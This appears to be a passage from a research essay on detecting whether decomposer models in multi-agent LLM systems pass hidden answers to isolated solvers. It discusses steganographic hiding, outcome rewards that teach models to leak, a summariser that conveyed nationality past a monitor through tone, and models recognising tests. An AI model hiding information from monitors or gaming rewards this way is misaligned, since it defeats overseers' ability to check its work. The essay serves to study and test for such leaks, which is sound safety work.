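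A language model can easily produce ordinary subquestions, so a decomposer would meet the second condition. If the decomposer and solver are copies of one model, something in their shared weights could serve as the key. The theorem therefore means that an overseer can't rule out a hidden answer by reading subquestions, however many look innocent, though it doesn't show that any model has learned to hide answers this way, or would. Statistical tests on samples have the same limit, because texts written under opposite conclusions could look alike to every practical test that lacks the key. A tester who can run the decomposer and calculate the exact probability of a text is better off, because the model under test then contains whatever serves as the key.

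*How to Subvert Backdoored Encryption* (Horel, Park and colleagues, 2018) proves that every fixed hiding scheme fails to carry hidden content in some distribution of ordinary messages, which favours the warden. That distribution can still contain a great deal of variety, so the result doesn't rely on the trivial case where only one message is possible.

The two theorems are compatible because they give the warden different advantages. In Hopper and colleagues' version, the prisoners share a key that the warden doesn't know. In the version by Horel and colleagues, the warden chooses what counts as an ordinary message after the prisoners have fully settled their scheme. Horel and colleagues note that people who already share a secret could still communicate undetected in this setting.

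This gives an overseer a reason to choose the format of the subquestions after training has ended. A code that the models learned for one style of writing may fail under new templates or a new rewording model. But an overseer who doesn't know the code can't use the theorem to find a format that defeats it, and such a format may be useless for asking questions. A capable model might also adapt its code to the new format, which would break the theorem's assumption that the scheme is fixed.

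Changing the messages is still a better defence than reading them. Hopper and colleagues also show that hidden content can survive a warden who alters messages, if the alterations are limited. Rewording therefore has to remove nearly all the choices the decomposer can make without changing the meaning. If it doesn't, the overseer may be unable to find the hidden answer in the text, but a solver that acts on that answer will still respond differently when the decomposer's conclusion changes.

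## When training rewards a decomposer for passing on its answer

A decomposer that can hide its answer in a subquestion may never do so. Whether it does depends largely on its training, and most of all on whether it gets more reward when its solvers reach the conclusion it already had.

### Why hide an answer instead of stating it?

In *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, A Ray (2022) considered models that work in several passes, each reading text from the pass before. Training usually rewards the final result, and Ray argued that this favours any pattern in the text that improves the result, whether or not people can interpret it. This can happen without any model planning a code, because some random variation in wording will coincide with correct answers, and training then makes that wording more common.

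In the comments, a reader called Vaniver asked why a model that already knew the answer wouldn't just give it and stop. But Vaniver did expect trouble when a later pass can't see something an earlier pass could. For example, a model that takes notes on a passage and later has to answer questions from the notes alone might pack extra information into the wording of the notes. In a tree of delegated questions, a model might hide the original question inside the subquestions.

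Ray replied that most research had rewarded correct answers and done little to penalise long reasoning, so models had little incentive to stop early. Ray expected straightforward reasoning to stay mostly open, but thought hiding reasoning would be advantageous when the model would rarely have written the open wording before training.

Developers often penalise a model for drifting from its original habits. If a model always uses a wording that it originally used with probability p, a common form of this penalty is log₂(1/p) bits. Suppose the original model wrote "When did" and "In what year did" equally often. A code based on that choice adds a penalty of 1 bit per use. If the original model would have called Paramore "the older of the two bands" once in 1,000 times, adding the phrase brings a penalty of about 10 bits. The code has the smaller penalty, but it helps only a solver that can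 read it, whereas any solver can understand the phrase.

A decomposer is in the position that worried Vaniver. Its solvers never see the original question, and it can't answer that question directly because the recomposer works from the subanswers. Suppose the decomposer would guess right on 80 per cent of some class of questions, while neutral subquestions would lead to the right answer on 60 per cent. If the solvers follow its hints, passing on its guesses raises the success rate to 80 per cent, and a reward for correct final answers reinforces the wording that conveyed them. If its guesses were right only half the time, the same reward would discourage hints. The incentive to hint is therefore strongest when a capable decomposer directs weaker solvers, as in VeriMAP, where GPT-4.1 planned for the cheaper GPT-4o mini.

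Developers already train planners by rewarding results. *E³-Orch* (2026) describes a method that trains the planning model but not the executors, with a reward that combines task performance, cost, and whether the plans are well formed and executable. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 to direct up to 100 subagents, with a reward that includes final performance. Neither reward has a term for keeping the planner's conclusion from the other models. A decomposer that only learns to imitate how humans split tasks would not have this particular incentive to pass on its answer.

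### Training on success alone

Tutoring provides the clearest measurements of what such a reward does. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to tutor a "student" model on mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely the more reward they earn. The tutor's reward was the student's success rate after the dialogue, minus a penalty λ if a third model decided, in any of several judgements, that the tutor had given away the answer or taught badly.

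| Tutor's training | Dialogues that gave away the solution | Gain in the student's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 11.3 points |
| Success only (λ = 0) | 89.5% | 36.2 points |
| Success with a moderate penalty (λ = 0.5) | 25.1% | 30.9 points |
| Success with a strong penalty (λ = 1.5) | 5.4% | 21.2 points |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to give the solution away in nine dialogues out of ten. The strong penalty nearly eliminated this, yet the student still gained almost twice as much as with the untrained tutor. The larger gain may reflect better teaching, or it may come from hints that the leak count missed. A separate model counted the leaks using the same instructions as the judge in training, so any hints too subtle for those instructions to catch would have helped the student without being counted.

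In Chen and colleagues' study, the decomposer that wrote out a whole solution as a "subquestion" was also trained this way. Their standard reward required the right output format and required another model, given the subquestions as hints, to solve the problem in at least one of several attempts. The decomposer that gave away the answer was trained with a variant that dropped the format requirement and rewarded success on a single attempt. Chen and colleagues found that general hints help a solver more when it has many attempts, while specific hints help more when it has only one, and the most specific hint is the solution. With the standard reward, they found no phrases such as "Answer is" in the subquestions for four test sets, though that check can find only stated conclusions.

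In both studies the solver saw the whole problem, so neither tested isolated solvers. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) came closer to splitting the work between separate models. Its decomposer proposes an intermediate result for a short program, and a solver with fixed weights writes the step that should produce it. The decomposer's reward depends on the probability the solver assigns to the correct step. Normally, the decomposer also learns to imitate reference subgoals, and it matches 75 to 80 per cent of them in training.

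When Zenkner and colleagues removed the imitation, the match fell to between 2 and 9 per cent. The solver's success on training tasks still rose, to 58–60 per cent on one of the two sets, although they describe the subgoals as degenerate by then. The system solved fewer than 20 per cent of new tasks. The solver may have guessed some steps without help, so these results are weak evidence of a hidden answer, but they do suggest that rewarding a solver's success isn't enough to keep the subgoals meaningful.

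### A summary that conveyed what it left out

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning would teach a model to get information past a monitor. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, summarised loan applications and then decided them from its own summaries, as a model did in Anwar and colleagues' later experiment. Its role was like the decomposer's when it wrote a summary and like the solver's when it made a decision.

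The researchers generated the applications so that comparing income with expenses gave the rewarded decision 70 per cent of the time, while the applicant's nationality gave it every time. A decision earned 1 if it matched the data and −1 if it didn't. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average no more than

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

An untrained copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash monitored the summaries by rating each one from 0 to 10 for references to nationality, including indirect ones. Each point reduced the summariser's reward by 0.1.

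Over five training runs, the average penalty fell below 0.002, so the monitor detected almost nothing wrong. Yet Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report in *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* that the model's decisions were nearly perfect, which is possible only with information about nationality. To confirm the cause, they changed the nationality on each application but kept everything else the same, including the rewarded decision, and the model's score dropped sharply. The tone of its summaries conveyed the nationality, as Anwar and colleagues also found.

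One experiment bears on Vaniver's question because the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The model still conveyed nationality only indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues think it already tended to avoid the subject, and that this affected what it tried during training. This fits Ray's argument that training can favour hiding information over stating it openly when the open wording is unlikely to begin with. The tutor, by contrast, already gave solutions away in 29 per cent of dialogues, so training had plenty of open leaks to reinforce.

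The leak also changed during training. At first, an untrained decision maker did about as well with the summaries as the trained one, so the tone could influence a model that had not been trained to read it. Later, the trained decision maker did much better, which suggests that the two steps had developed a partly private convention. A tester who replaces the real solver with an untrained model could therefore underestimate a leak that developed late in training.

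### Separating the decomposer's reward from the outcome

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for everything that follows. If r_i is the reward for step i, training favours the action that maximises

r_i + E[γ r_(i+1) + γ² r_(i+2) + …],

where E is the expected value and γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. Farquhar and colleagues' alternative is *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. It favours the action that maximises

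r_i^I + r_i^A.

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this judgement without observing what happens next. For a decomposition, the overseer would rate the subquestions before any solver answered them, and the final answer would not affect the decomposer's reward.

In the loan experiment, both methods received exactly the same feedback, with the monitor's rating serving as approval. MONA simply didn't pass the reward for the decision back to the summary. Assuming that both rewards count equally and that the decision maker uses the summary as well as possible, a summary would earn the following credit:

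| Summary | Monitor's score | Average decision reward | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Mentions nationality, with a rating of 7 | −0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Conveys nationality unnoticed | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The monitor makes an open mention earn slightly less than a neutral summary, but under ordinary training a leak the monitor misses earns far more than either. Under MONA, that leak earns no more than a neutral summary. In the experiment, the MONA model scored about 0.4, the best possible score without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

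MONA gives the model no reason to start leaking, but because neutral and leaky summaries tie here, it would also give a model that already leaked no reason to stop. Training it to stop would require higher approval for the honest action. In a separate test, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always cheated in a simple grid game. MONA trained it to stop, but the approval came from a policy that played as intended.

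#### The theorem on control incentives

Farquhar and colleagues describe the difference using *control incentives*. An agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it directly could increase the agent's reward. In a causal diagram, this requires a path of arrows from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for that action.

Their Theorem 3.1 compares the agent's incentives at step i under the two methods. Ordinary training gives it an incentive to control every state and reward from that step to the end, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the immediate reward, the approval and the immediate result of its action.

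The proof traces the paths by which an action affects rewards. The action affects the next state, which affects the one after that, and so on to every later reward. Ordinary training counts all those rewards towards the action, so each state along the way lies on a path to a counted reward. MONA doesn't count later rewards towards the action, so no path through a later state leads to a counted reward.

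For a decomposer, the solvers' answers are later states, so training would give it no incentive to steer them. It would still have an incentive to write subquestions that look useful to the overseer. The theorem also doesn't cover what the solvers learn. If developers train the solvers on final results, the solvers still benefit from reading any hint that a subquestion happens to contain.

#### Approval that depends on results

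The leak came back when Farquhar and colleagues switched to calculating approval by giving each summary to a frozen decision maker and using the resulting reward. The summariser then learned to influence that decision maker through the tone of its summaries, even though training still ignored the summariser's own later reward. Chen and colleagues' reward for subquestions has the same weakness, because it depends on whether another model succeeds with them.

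Asking for a prediction instead of running a solver is safer, but it doesn't always help. Farquhar and colleagues describe an overseer who consults a prediction market about a summary. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, expect a good score and bid the price up, without telling the overseer why. A strong model that rates subquestions could similarly favour a decomposition that hints at the answer, because it predicts that solvers will follow the hint. The overseer would have to ask whether the subquestions help solvers find the facts, not how likely the final answer is to be right.

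Approval given without seeing results may also be too poor a guide. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) returned to the grid game, in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. When a learned model gave the approval, the agent in the best calibrated run did not cheat, but it did what its designers intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases, compared with 99.9 per cent with ideal approval.

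### Less incentive to leak is not proof of no leak

Farquhar and colleagues are explicit about what MONA leaves unsolved:

- **Faults within one step remain.** A decomposer can still earn approval with a single subquestion that the overseer misjudges. An overseer who also believes that Paramore is older might see nothing wrong with "Paramore, the older of the two bands".
- **Performance may fall.** The MONA model got about 70 per cent of loan decisions right by the biased data, against nearly all for ordinary training. Here the lower score was the fairer one, but MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of 2025.
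- **A model may leak for other reasons.** It may have acquired goals or habits that this training did not create, or the subquestion that looks best to the overseer may happen to carry a hint.

An incentive to leak is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a leak. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, two agents bidding in a series of auctions could have earned more by secretly coordinating. During ordinary training they tried several signals, including one hidden in the size of the opening bid, but never settled on any of them. The researchers suspect that problems with their training setup were the cause. An auditor who looked only at the reward would have wrongly predicted that the agents would develop a lasting code.

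Theorem 3.1 describes the training objective and would be the same whatever the summaries contained. The evidence that the MONA model didn't use nationality came from changing the nationality and comparing the model's scores. That comparison detects a dependence on nationality whatever its cause, but only in the applications tested. An overseer needs both to change the training and to run the test, because the training change makes leaks less likely on questions nobody will test, and the test can catch a leak that the training failed to prevent.

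If developers find a leak with a test and then add that test to an ordinary outcome-based reward, training may produce a decomposer whose leaks the test no longer detects. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria. Keeping the test out of the reward avoids this selection pressure.

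## Testing by planting a conclusion in the decomposer

In the loan experiment, the researchers confirmed the leak by changing only an applicant's nationality. A tester can check a decomposer the same way, by changing only the conclusion it starts from. If the solvers' answers then change, the conclusion has influenced them, whether through a phrase, the choice of subquestions or a code that no reader could find.

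### One question, two conclusions

For the question about The Shins and Paramore, the test has five steps:

1. The tester gives the decomposer the question and a *planted conclusion*, b₁. This could be a note saying that earlier work found Paramore to be the older band.
2. The decomposer writes its subquestions under its usual instructions.
3. The solvers answer them in fresh contexts, without seeing the question or the note.
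4. The tester repeats the run with the opposite conclusion, b₂, in an otherwise identical note. The solvers and their settings stay the same.
5. The tester compares the answers to subquestions whose correct answer is the same either way, such as the year The Shins formed.

Under outcome-level noninterference, that year would have the same distribution in both runs. The answers in a single pair of runs can still differ by chance. If a solver answers 1996 in 90 per cent of runs and 2006 in the rest, two runs with identical subquestions will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of the time. The tester therefore also needs pairs of runs with the same planted conclusion, to measure how often answers differ by chance.

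False conclusions are the most informative ones to plant. If the decomposer believes that The Shins are older and the solver answers 1996, the solver may have followed a hint or remembered the date. If the planted conclusion is that Paramore is older and the solver's answer changes from 1996 to 2006, honest work can't explain the change. A false conclusion also makes the same leak easier to see. Suppose a solver is right 90 per cent of the time without hints, and a hint completely determines its answer. A true hint raises its accuracy by 10 points, which looks like the result of good decomposition, while a false hint lowers it by 90 points.

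The test should measure the shift towards the planted error, because solvers make some of these errors unaided. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, gave small models adding and counting problems with four possible answers. In 15 to 27 per cent of cases, the models chose the wrong answer that the researchers later planted, before anyone had suggested it. If a question has more than two possible answers, the tester can plant a different wrong one in each of two runs and use each run as the baseline for the other.

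### The experiment of 2023

The closest existing experiment is by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who used 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four datasets. They tested one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3 and now many generations old. They added a user remark to each question, suggesting a wrong answer and asking what the model thought. The model answered in three ways: by *chain of thought* (reasoning step by step before answering), by writing and answering subquestions in one context, and by sending each subquestion to an isolated solver.

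| Method | Accuracy without the suggestion | Fall after a wrong suggestion | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 21.3 points | 64.7% |
| Decomposition in one context | 85.6% | 29.1 points | 56.5% |
| Decomposition with isolated solvers | 81.8% | 9.2 points | 72.6% |

Isolation lowered accuracy by about four points on ordinary questions, but made the system the most accurate of the three when the user was wrong. Splitting the question wasn't enough, since accuracy fell most with decomposition in one context. Two of the four datasets offered only two choices per question, which, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues note, probably skewed the size of the effect.

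Their other tests of bias are less helpful. In one, every worked example in the prompt had "A" as its correct answer. This lowered the model's accuracy by 7.1 points when it answered without reasoning, but by only 1.2 points with chain of thought and 2.8 with decomposition in one context. Accuracy with isolated solvers rose by 2.1 points, probably by chance. In another test, users described their own views before asking for an opinion. Answers disagreed with the user 14.7 per cent of the time with isolated solvers and about 5 per cent with the other two methods. A model that ignored the user's views would disagree 50 per cent of the time. Radhakrishnan and colleagues doubt that the isolated solvers were resisting the user's views. They think the decomposer often failed to convey those views in its subquestions.

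They also altered the reasoning itself. When they put a mistake into one step and had the model redo the later steps, the final answer changed for 9.6 per cent of questions with chain of thought, 28.7 per cent with decomposition in one context and 33.6 per cent with isolated solvers. They then cut the reasoning short to score how much the final answer depended on the full text. Isolated solvers again scored highest, at 20.5, compared with 10.8 for chain of thought and 11.7 for decomposition in one context. Both tests measure whether the recomposer uses the subanswers, not whether the decomposer influenced them, so a system whose subanswers all repeat the decomposer's conclusion could score very well.

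### Separating the decomposer from the recomposer

The 9.2-point fall doesn't isolate the bias that got through the subquestions, because the recomposer also saw the question with the wrong suggestion attached. It was instructed to defer entirely to the subanswers, but it may not always have done so. Some or all of the fall could therefore have come from this last step rather than from biased subquestions.

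An experiment with four conditions would separate the two. The tester shows the suggestion to the decomposer only, to the recomposer only, to both or to neither. The 2023 experiment covers just two of these conditions, and very different results in the other two would fit its figures. The last three columns here are invented to show this:

| Who sees the wrong suggestion | 2023 result | Decomposer alone responsible | Recomposer alone responsible | Both contribute |
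|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Decomposer only | Not tested | 72.6% | 81.8% | 78.8% |
| Recomposer only | Not tested | 81.8% | 72.6% | 76.6% |
| Both | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |

In the last column, biasing only the decomposer lowers the score by 3.0 points, and biasing only the recomposer lowers it by 5.2. When both are given the suggestion, the score falls by 9.2 points, which is 1.0 more than the sum of the separate drops. This could happen if a biased recomposer is more likely to accept a subanswer that a biased decomposer has slanted.

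The design needs only two decompositions per question, one written with the suggestion and one without. The solvers answer each decomposition once, and the recomposer combines each set of subanswers twice, once with the suggestion and once without. Reusing the subanswers removes a source of noise, because any difference between two recompositions of the same set must come from the recomposer.

This design compares final answers, so the decomposer-only condition can also detect a biased omission, such as the list of candidate factors that stopped before 641.

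The tester should record how often the final answer changes to the suggested one, as well as accuracy, because an extra remark in the prompt might lower accuracy just by distracting the decomposer. The test should also include a control with an irrelevant remark of the same length. Hu and Ramachandran used such a control. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, given a correct note and 32 copies of a false one, scored 15 points lower than with no notes. With neutral filler in place of the false copies, it scored 33 points higher, so the length of the added text didn't cause the drop.

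### What newer models do

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Mistaken users still influence newer models when everything happens in one context. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, and found that the user nearly always swayed both the reasoning and the answer, or neither. Other recent studies cover separate steps between a decomposer's belief and the final answer.

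Decomposers also pass on mistaken beliefs that nobody planted. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, look up facts on the web, either directly or through executors with separate contexts. One question was when the book *The Night We Met* came out. The book was published in 2026, after GPT-5's training data ends, and GPT-5 asked its executor for the release year of a song with the same title. The executor gave the song's correct year, 2015, which was the wrong answer to the original question.

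When GPT-5 had to delegate questions about recent books and added a description of what kind of work it thought the title was, that description was right only 6 per cent of the time. It answered 60 per cent of questions about these books correctly when it delegated, compared with 91 per cent when it searched for itself. Other problems contributed to this gap, such as executors not reporting that a web page had failed to load. GPT-5's mistakes reached the executors by the same route as a planted conclusion would, although they were about the question's subject rather than its answer.

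A solver can still answer wrongly after seeing contrary evidence. For another 2026 novel, *The Calamity Club*, GPT-5 asked the executor for the year of a film. The novel appeared three times in the executor's search results, but the executor guessed 1913, and GPT-5 gave that as its final answer.

Hu and Ramachandran measured this susceptibility. In one of their problems, a list of spending shows that dining cost more than groceries, but the parent agent says in a note that groceries cost the most. With 32 copies of such a note and nothing to contradict it, models of four sizes followed it in 69 to 97 per cent of cases, even though the list was enough to find the right answer. The accuracy of the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 84 to 6 per cent. When the researchers added a single correct note, that model followed the false notes in only 2 per cent of cases. This is worrying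 for isolated solvers, which by design receive nothing from other workers that might contradict a hint. However, these were small models answering without reasoning, and 32 copies of a note are a much stronger hint than a phrase in a subquestion.

Stojanovska and colleagues found a delegating model, acting as recomposer, that rejected a correct subanswer. An executor had correctly dated the book *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016, but the delegating model produced 2022 from memory and wrote in its reasoning that the "Subagent is wrong." Across all their tests, the delegating models challenged only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of correct answers. The recomposer may therefore be the smaller problem in newer systems, but nobody in that study had suggested a wrong answer to it.

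### How many pairs of runs

Suppose a tester plants opposite conclusions on 300 different questions, with solvers set to give their most probable answer, and no answer changes. If a change really occurred in a fraction p of such pairs, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent pairs would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p that leaves at least a 5 per cent chance of this result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

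so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. It may not be zero. After n pairs without a change the bound is roughly 3/n, so getting it down to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 pairs. A single changed answer among the 300 raises it from 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

The calculation depends on the pairs being independent. If a tester instead runs 30 questions ten times each, and a decomposer that leaks on a question does so every time, the ten runs provide no more information than one, and the bound rises to 9.5 per cent. Adding questions is therefore usually more useful than repeating them. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, studied a model that splits biographies into separate claims, and allowed for this problem by treating all claims about the same person as one unit when estimating uncertainty.

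When solvers sample their answers, some pairs will differ by chance, so the direction of the differences matters. McNemar's test ignores the pairs that agree. Suppose 20 of 300 pairs give different dates for The Shins, and in 15 of them the date is later when the decomposer believes Paramore is older. Without a leak, each of the 20 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4 per cent of the time. This result is some evidence of a leak, but not overwhelming evidence.

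Separating the decomposer's effect from the recomposer's takes more data. If the answers with and without the suggestion were independent samples, the 9.2-point fall in the 2023 experiment would have a margin of error of about 3.3 points either way. The fall is clearly real, but a decomposer effect of 3 points would be too small to detect with that margin. Halving the margin would require 4,800 questions instead of 1,200. Comparing answers question by question would require fewer, because questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong would then add no noise.

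A test of decomposers should also count only the subquestions that the planted conclusion could plausibly affect, since including others dilutes the measured rate. Yen altered a year in each biography and looked for claims that restored the original year. With an instruction inviting corrections, the model contradicted its source in 4.3 per cent of all claims, but most claims contained no year that it could have corrected. Of the 170 claims that gave either the altered or the original year, 108 (64 per cent) gave the original.

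### Is a planted conclusion like the decomposer's own?

A decomposer may treat a conclusion planted in a note differently from one it worked out itself. The test would overstate the leak if the decomposer repeated the note to the solvers as useful background, and understate it if the decomposer treated the note as unreliable and wrote unusually careful subquestions.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared ways of giving a model false beliefs, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F rather than the usual 350 °F. A persuasive prompt was enough to make the model use the false fact in tasks such as writing code for an oven. But the model often dropped the fact when it was told to scrutinise its beliefs or when another model argued with it. A decomposer that reasons at length before writing subquestions might similarly reject a planted note.

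Training produced sturdier beliefs. Slocum and colleagues wrote 40,000 artificial documents consistent with each false fact and trained the model on them, mixed with ordinary web pages. The resulting beliefs usually survived scrutiny and debate, and inside the model they looked much like genuine knowledge. The exceptions were false facts that contradicted basic science or history, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. This method should easily teach a model that Paramore is a few years older than it is. The tester would have to train the decomposer but not the solver, because a solver with the same training would also hold the false belief, and its own errors would look like leaks.

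This is too expensive for thousands of questions, so prompts are still more practical for a large test, and training can serve as a check on a few questions. Some evidence suggests that the source of a belief matters little to its effect. In *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), accepting false testimony from outside harmed agents about as much as forming a false belief themselves. Hu and Ramachandran also ran a version in which the parent agent reached the false conclusion itself, from an incomplete list of transactions, and corrected it after seeing the rest. With 32 copies of the parent's own false note, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 43 points, compared with 38 for notes the researchers had written for the same kind of task. But in both studies the false belief was passed on openly, so the results don't show whether a decomposer is as likely to disguise a planted conclusion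 as its own.

Yen's method alters the source instead of planting a conclusion in the model. The model had already learned the original year, and changing it in the source made that knowledge recognisable if it appeared in a claim. How often it appeared depended heavily on the instructions. When they didn't invite corrections, at most 0.5 per cent of claims contradicted the source, and most of those flagged under the two most ordinary prompts turned out on inspection to be other kinds of error. A tester could similarly alter a document that a decomposer has to work from and search the decomposer's subquestions for the original fact. This would find stated facts but not hints or codes. Yen's model, Qwen2.5-7B, was small, so the rates may not carry over to stronger decomposers, which have more knowledge to insert.

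On a hard question, the decomposer may conclude yes in some runs and no in others even without a planted note. A tester can also compare the solvers' answers between these two groups of runs. This isn't a true experiment, because a decomposer that happens to remember a misleading fact may both reach the wrong conclusion and include that fact in a subquestion as legitimate context.

### When the decomposer notices

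One way to plant a conclusion is to write it into the decomposer's own earlier output, as if it had reached the conclusion itself, but models can sometimes tell that they didn't write the text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models about matters of taste, such as whether they preferred independent or blockbuster games, and inserted text arguing for the option each model normally rejected. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 per cent of these insertions as foreign, depending on where the text was placed, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. When asked in the most effective way, it identified 95 per cent of the insertions into its reasoning.

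Noticing an insertion and resisting it were largely separate. When the researchers inserted the start of an answer, Claude Opus 4.5 often flagged the text as foreign but went along with it. When they inserted reasoning or a false earlier reply, it more often returned to its usual preference without flagging anything. The second behavior is the greater danger for this test, because a decomposer that ignores the planted conclusion in both runs can give away its own conclusion while the solvers' answers stay the same across runs.

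The tester can check for this by copying the decomposer's conversation once it has written the subquestions and asking the copy which band is older. If the plant held in only half of 300 pairs, only 150 pairs count as tests, and the upper bound if no changes are found is 2 per cent instead of 1. Looking only at the pairs in which the plant held can instead overstate the effect. A decomposer accepts the plant most easily where it knows least, and if the solver is the same model, it too will know little there and follow hints readily. The tester should therefore report the result for all pairs first.

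Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar style mainly made models flag the text, while disagreement with their preferences mainly made them return to their usual answer. This suggests taking the planted reasoning from one of the decomposer's own runs that ended in the wanted conclusion, and choosing questions on which the decomposer has no firm opinion. Another option, for testers with access to the model's internals, is to alter its internal activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), when researchers put a word into a model's reply, the model usually called it an accident. When they also added the matching concept to the model's internal activity before that point, the model said it had meant the word.

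The decomposer may also recognise the whole situation as a test. Evidence on how much this matters is mixed, and suspicion can push the result either way. *SayDo* (2026), which had models control simulated robots, found suspicion of a test in the models' reasoning in 19 per cent of hazardous tasks given in a single turn, and in 6 per cent of those where the model acted step by step. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it was suspicious and 39 per cent of the others. In another episode, however, a model noted that it was probably in a test, guessed that the dangerous action was expected, and carried it out.

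With a planted conclusion, both runs contain a note, so suspicion about notes in general should affect them equally. That suspicion could still hide a leak, because a decomposer that suspects a test may write neutral subquestions in both runs. To check for this, the tester could plant the conclusion in material the decomposer ordinarily receives, such as a summary from an earlier agent, and see whether the rate of changed answers rises.

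## Measuring how much of the answer a reader can extract

Planting a conclusion won't show whether a decomposition gives the answer away if the decomposer ignores the planted conclusion and passes its own to the solver. A tester can instead plant nothing and try to infer the decomposer's conclusion from the subquestions. If another model can predict the final answer from them before any solver has replied, the decomposition may have given the answer away.

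### Guessing before the solvers reply

The test uses a *reader*, a model that takes no part in answering the question:

1. The decomposer splits a set of questions as usual. The tester keeps the subquestions and leaves out the subanswers.
2. The reader receives an original question with its subquestions, and has to guess the final answer at once, without working anything out.
3. In a fresh context, the reader guesses again from the same question and a control decomposition, such as one by a blind decomposer.
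4. The tester compares the two sets of guesses.

The control is necessary because even a neutral split can make a question easier. The reader is not allowed any working because it could otherwise recall when both bands formed and answer from any split that named them. In later rounds, the control must also include any earlier subanswers that appear in the subquestions.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. To find out what the decomposer believes, the tester asks a copy of its conversation after each split, and the decomposer turns out to be right on 800. All the percentages in this table are invented:

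| | Reader sees the control | Reader sees the decomposer's split |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses where the decomposer is right (800 questions) | 60% | 85% |
| Correct guesses where the decomposer is wrong (200 questions) | 45% | 20% |
| Correct guesses overall | 57% | 72% |
| Guesses that match the decomposer's conclusion | 59% | 84% |

The reader's accuracy rose by 15 points overall but fell by 25 points on the 200 questions that the decomposer got wrong. A good split should help on those questions too, so the overall rise probably doesn't just reflect good splitting. The margin of error on the fall is about 9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The decomposer could have caused the same fall by misunderstanding the questions, but the solvers would inherit that error too.

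The reader sees all the subquestions together, so it may notice a signal in their order that a solver given only one subquestion could not. The tester should therefore repeat the test, showing the reader one subquestion at a time. A leak that appears only in the full set can still influence the recomposer.

### Explanations that give away the answer

The idea comes from research on models that explain their own answers. One way to judge an explanation is by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answer, but an explanation can do that by repeating the answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a question about what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The options are passing out, death and exhaustion, and the explanation is that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted.

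Their observer was T5-Base, a small language model. It guessed the answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If it guessed correctly from the explanation alone, they counted the explanation as leaking. They then calculated how much the explanation added to the question, separately for the two groups:

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

LAS₀ is the average gain in correct guesses among explanations that don't leak, and LAS₁ is the average gain among those that do. LAS is the mean of the two, so the larger group doesn't dominate the score. For example, if 90 leaking explanations raise the observer's accuracy by 20 points and 10 non-leaking ones lower it by 10, the plain average is a gain of 17 points, but the LAS is 5.

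About 85 per cent of human-written explanations for common-sense questions leaked the answer, as did about 97 per cent of those for questions about how two sentences relate. Hase and colleagues don't consider this a fault, since a good explanation often names what it explains. Leakage is harder to justify in a subquestion, because the solver is supposed to work without knowing the conclusion.

When crowd workers rated the explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave the answer away. People who approve subquestions by how good they look might likewise favour those that reveal the answer, which would undermine training methods that rely on such approval.

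The observer, T5-Base, also missed many leaks. Three of the researchers took its place for 600 items and could tell the answer from the explanation alone in 428 of them. T5-Base had classed 87 of those 428 explanations as clean, which is 41 per cent of the 214 it passed.

An overseer could sort decompositions into the same two groups by whether a reader can guess the decomposer's conclusion from them. If the whole system beats the decomposer's unaided guesses even where the reader couldn't guess that conclusion, the solvers are probably contributing something. On yes-or-no questions, a reader guessing at random is still right half the time, so the sorting works better with more answer options or several readers.

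### A model that knows the code and one that doesn't

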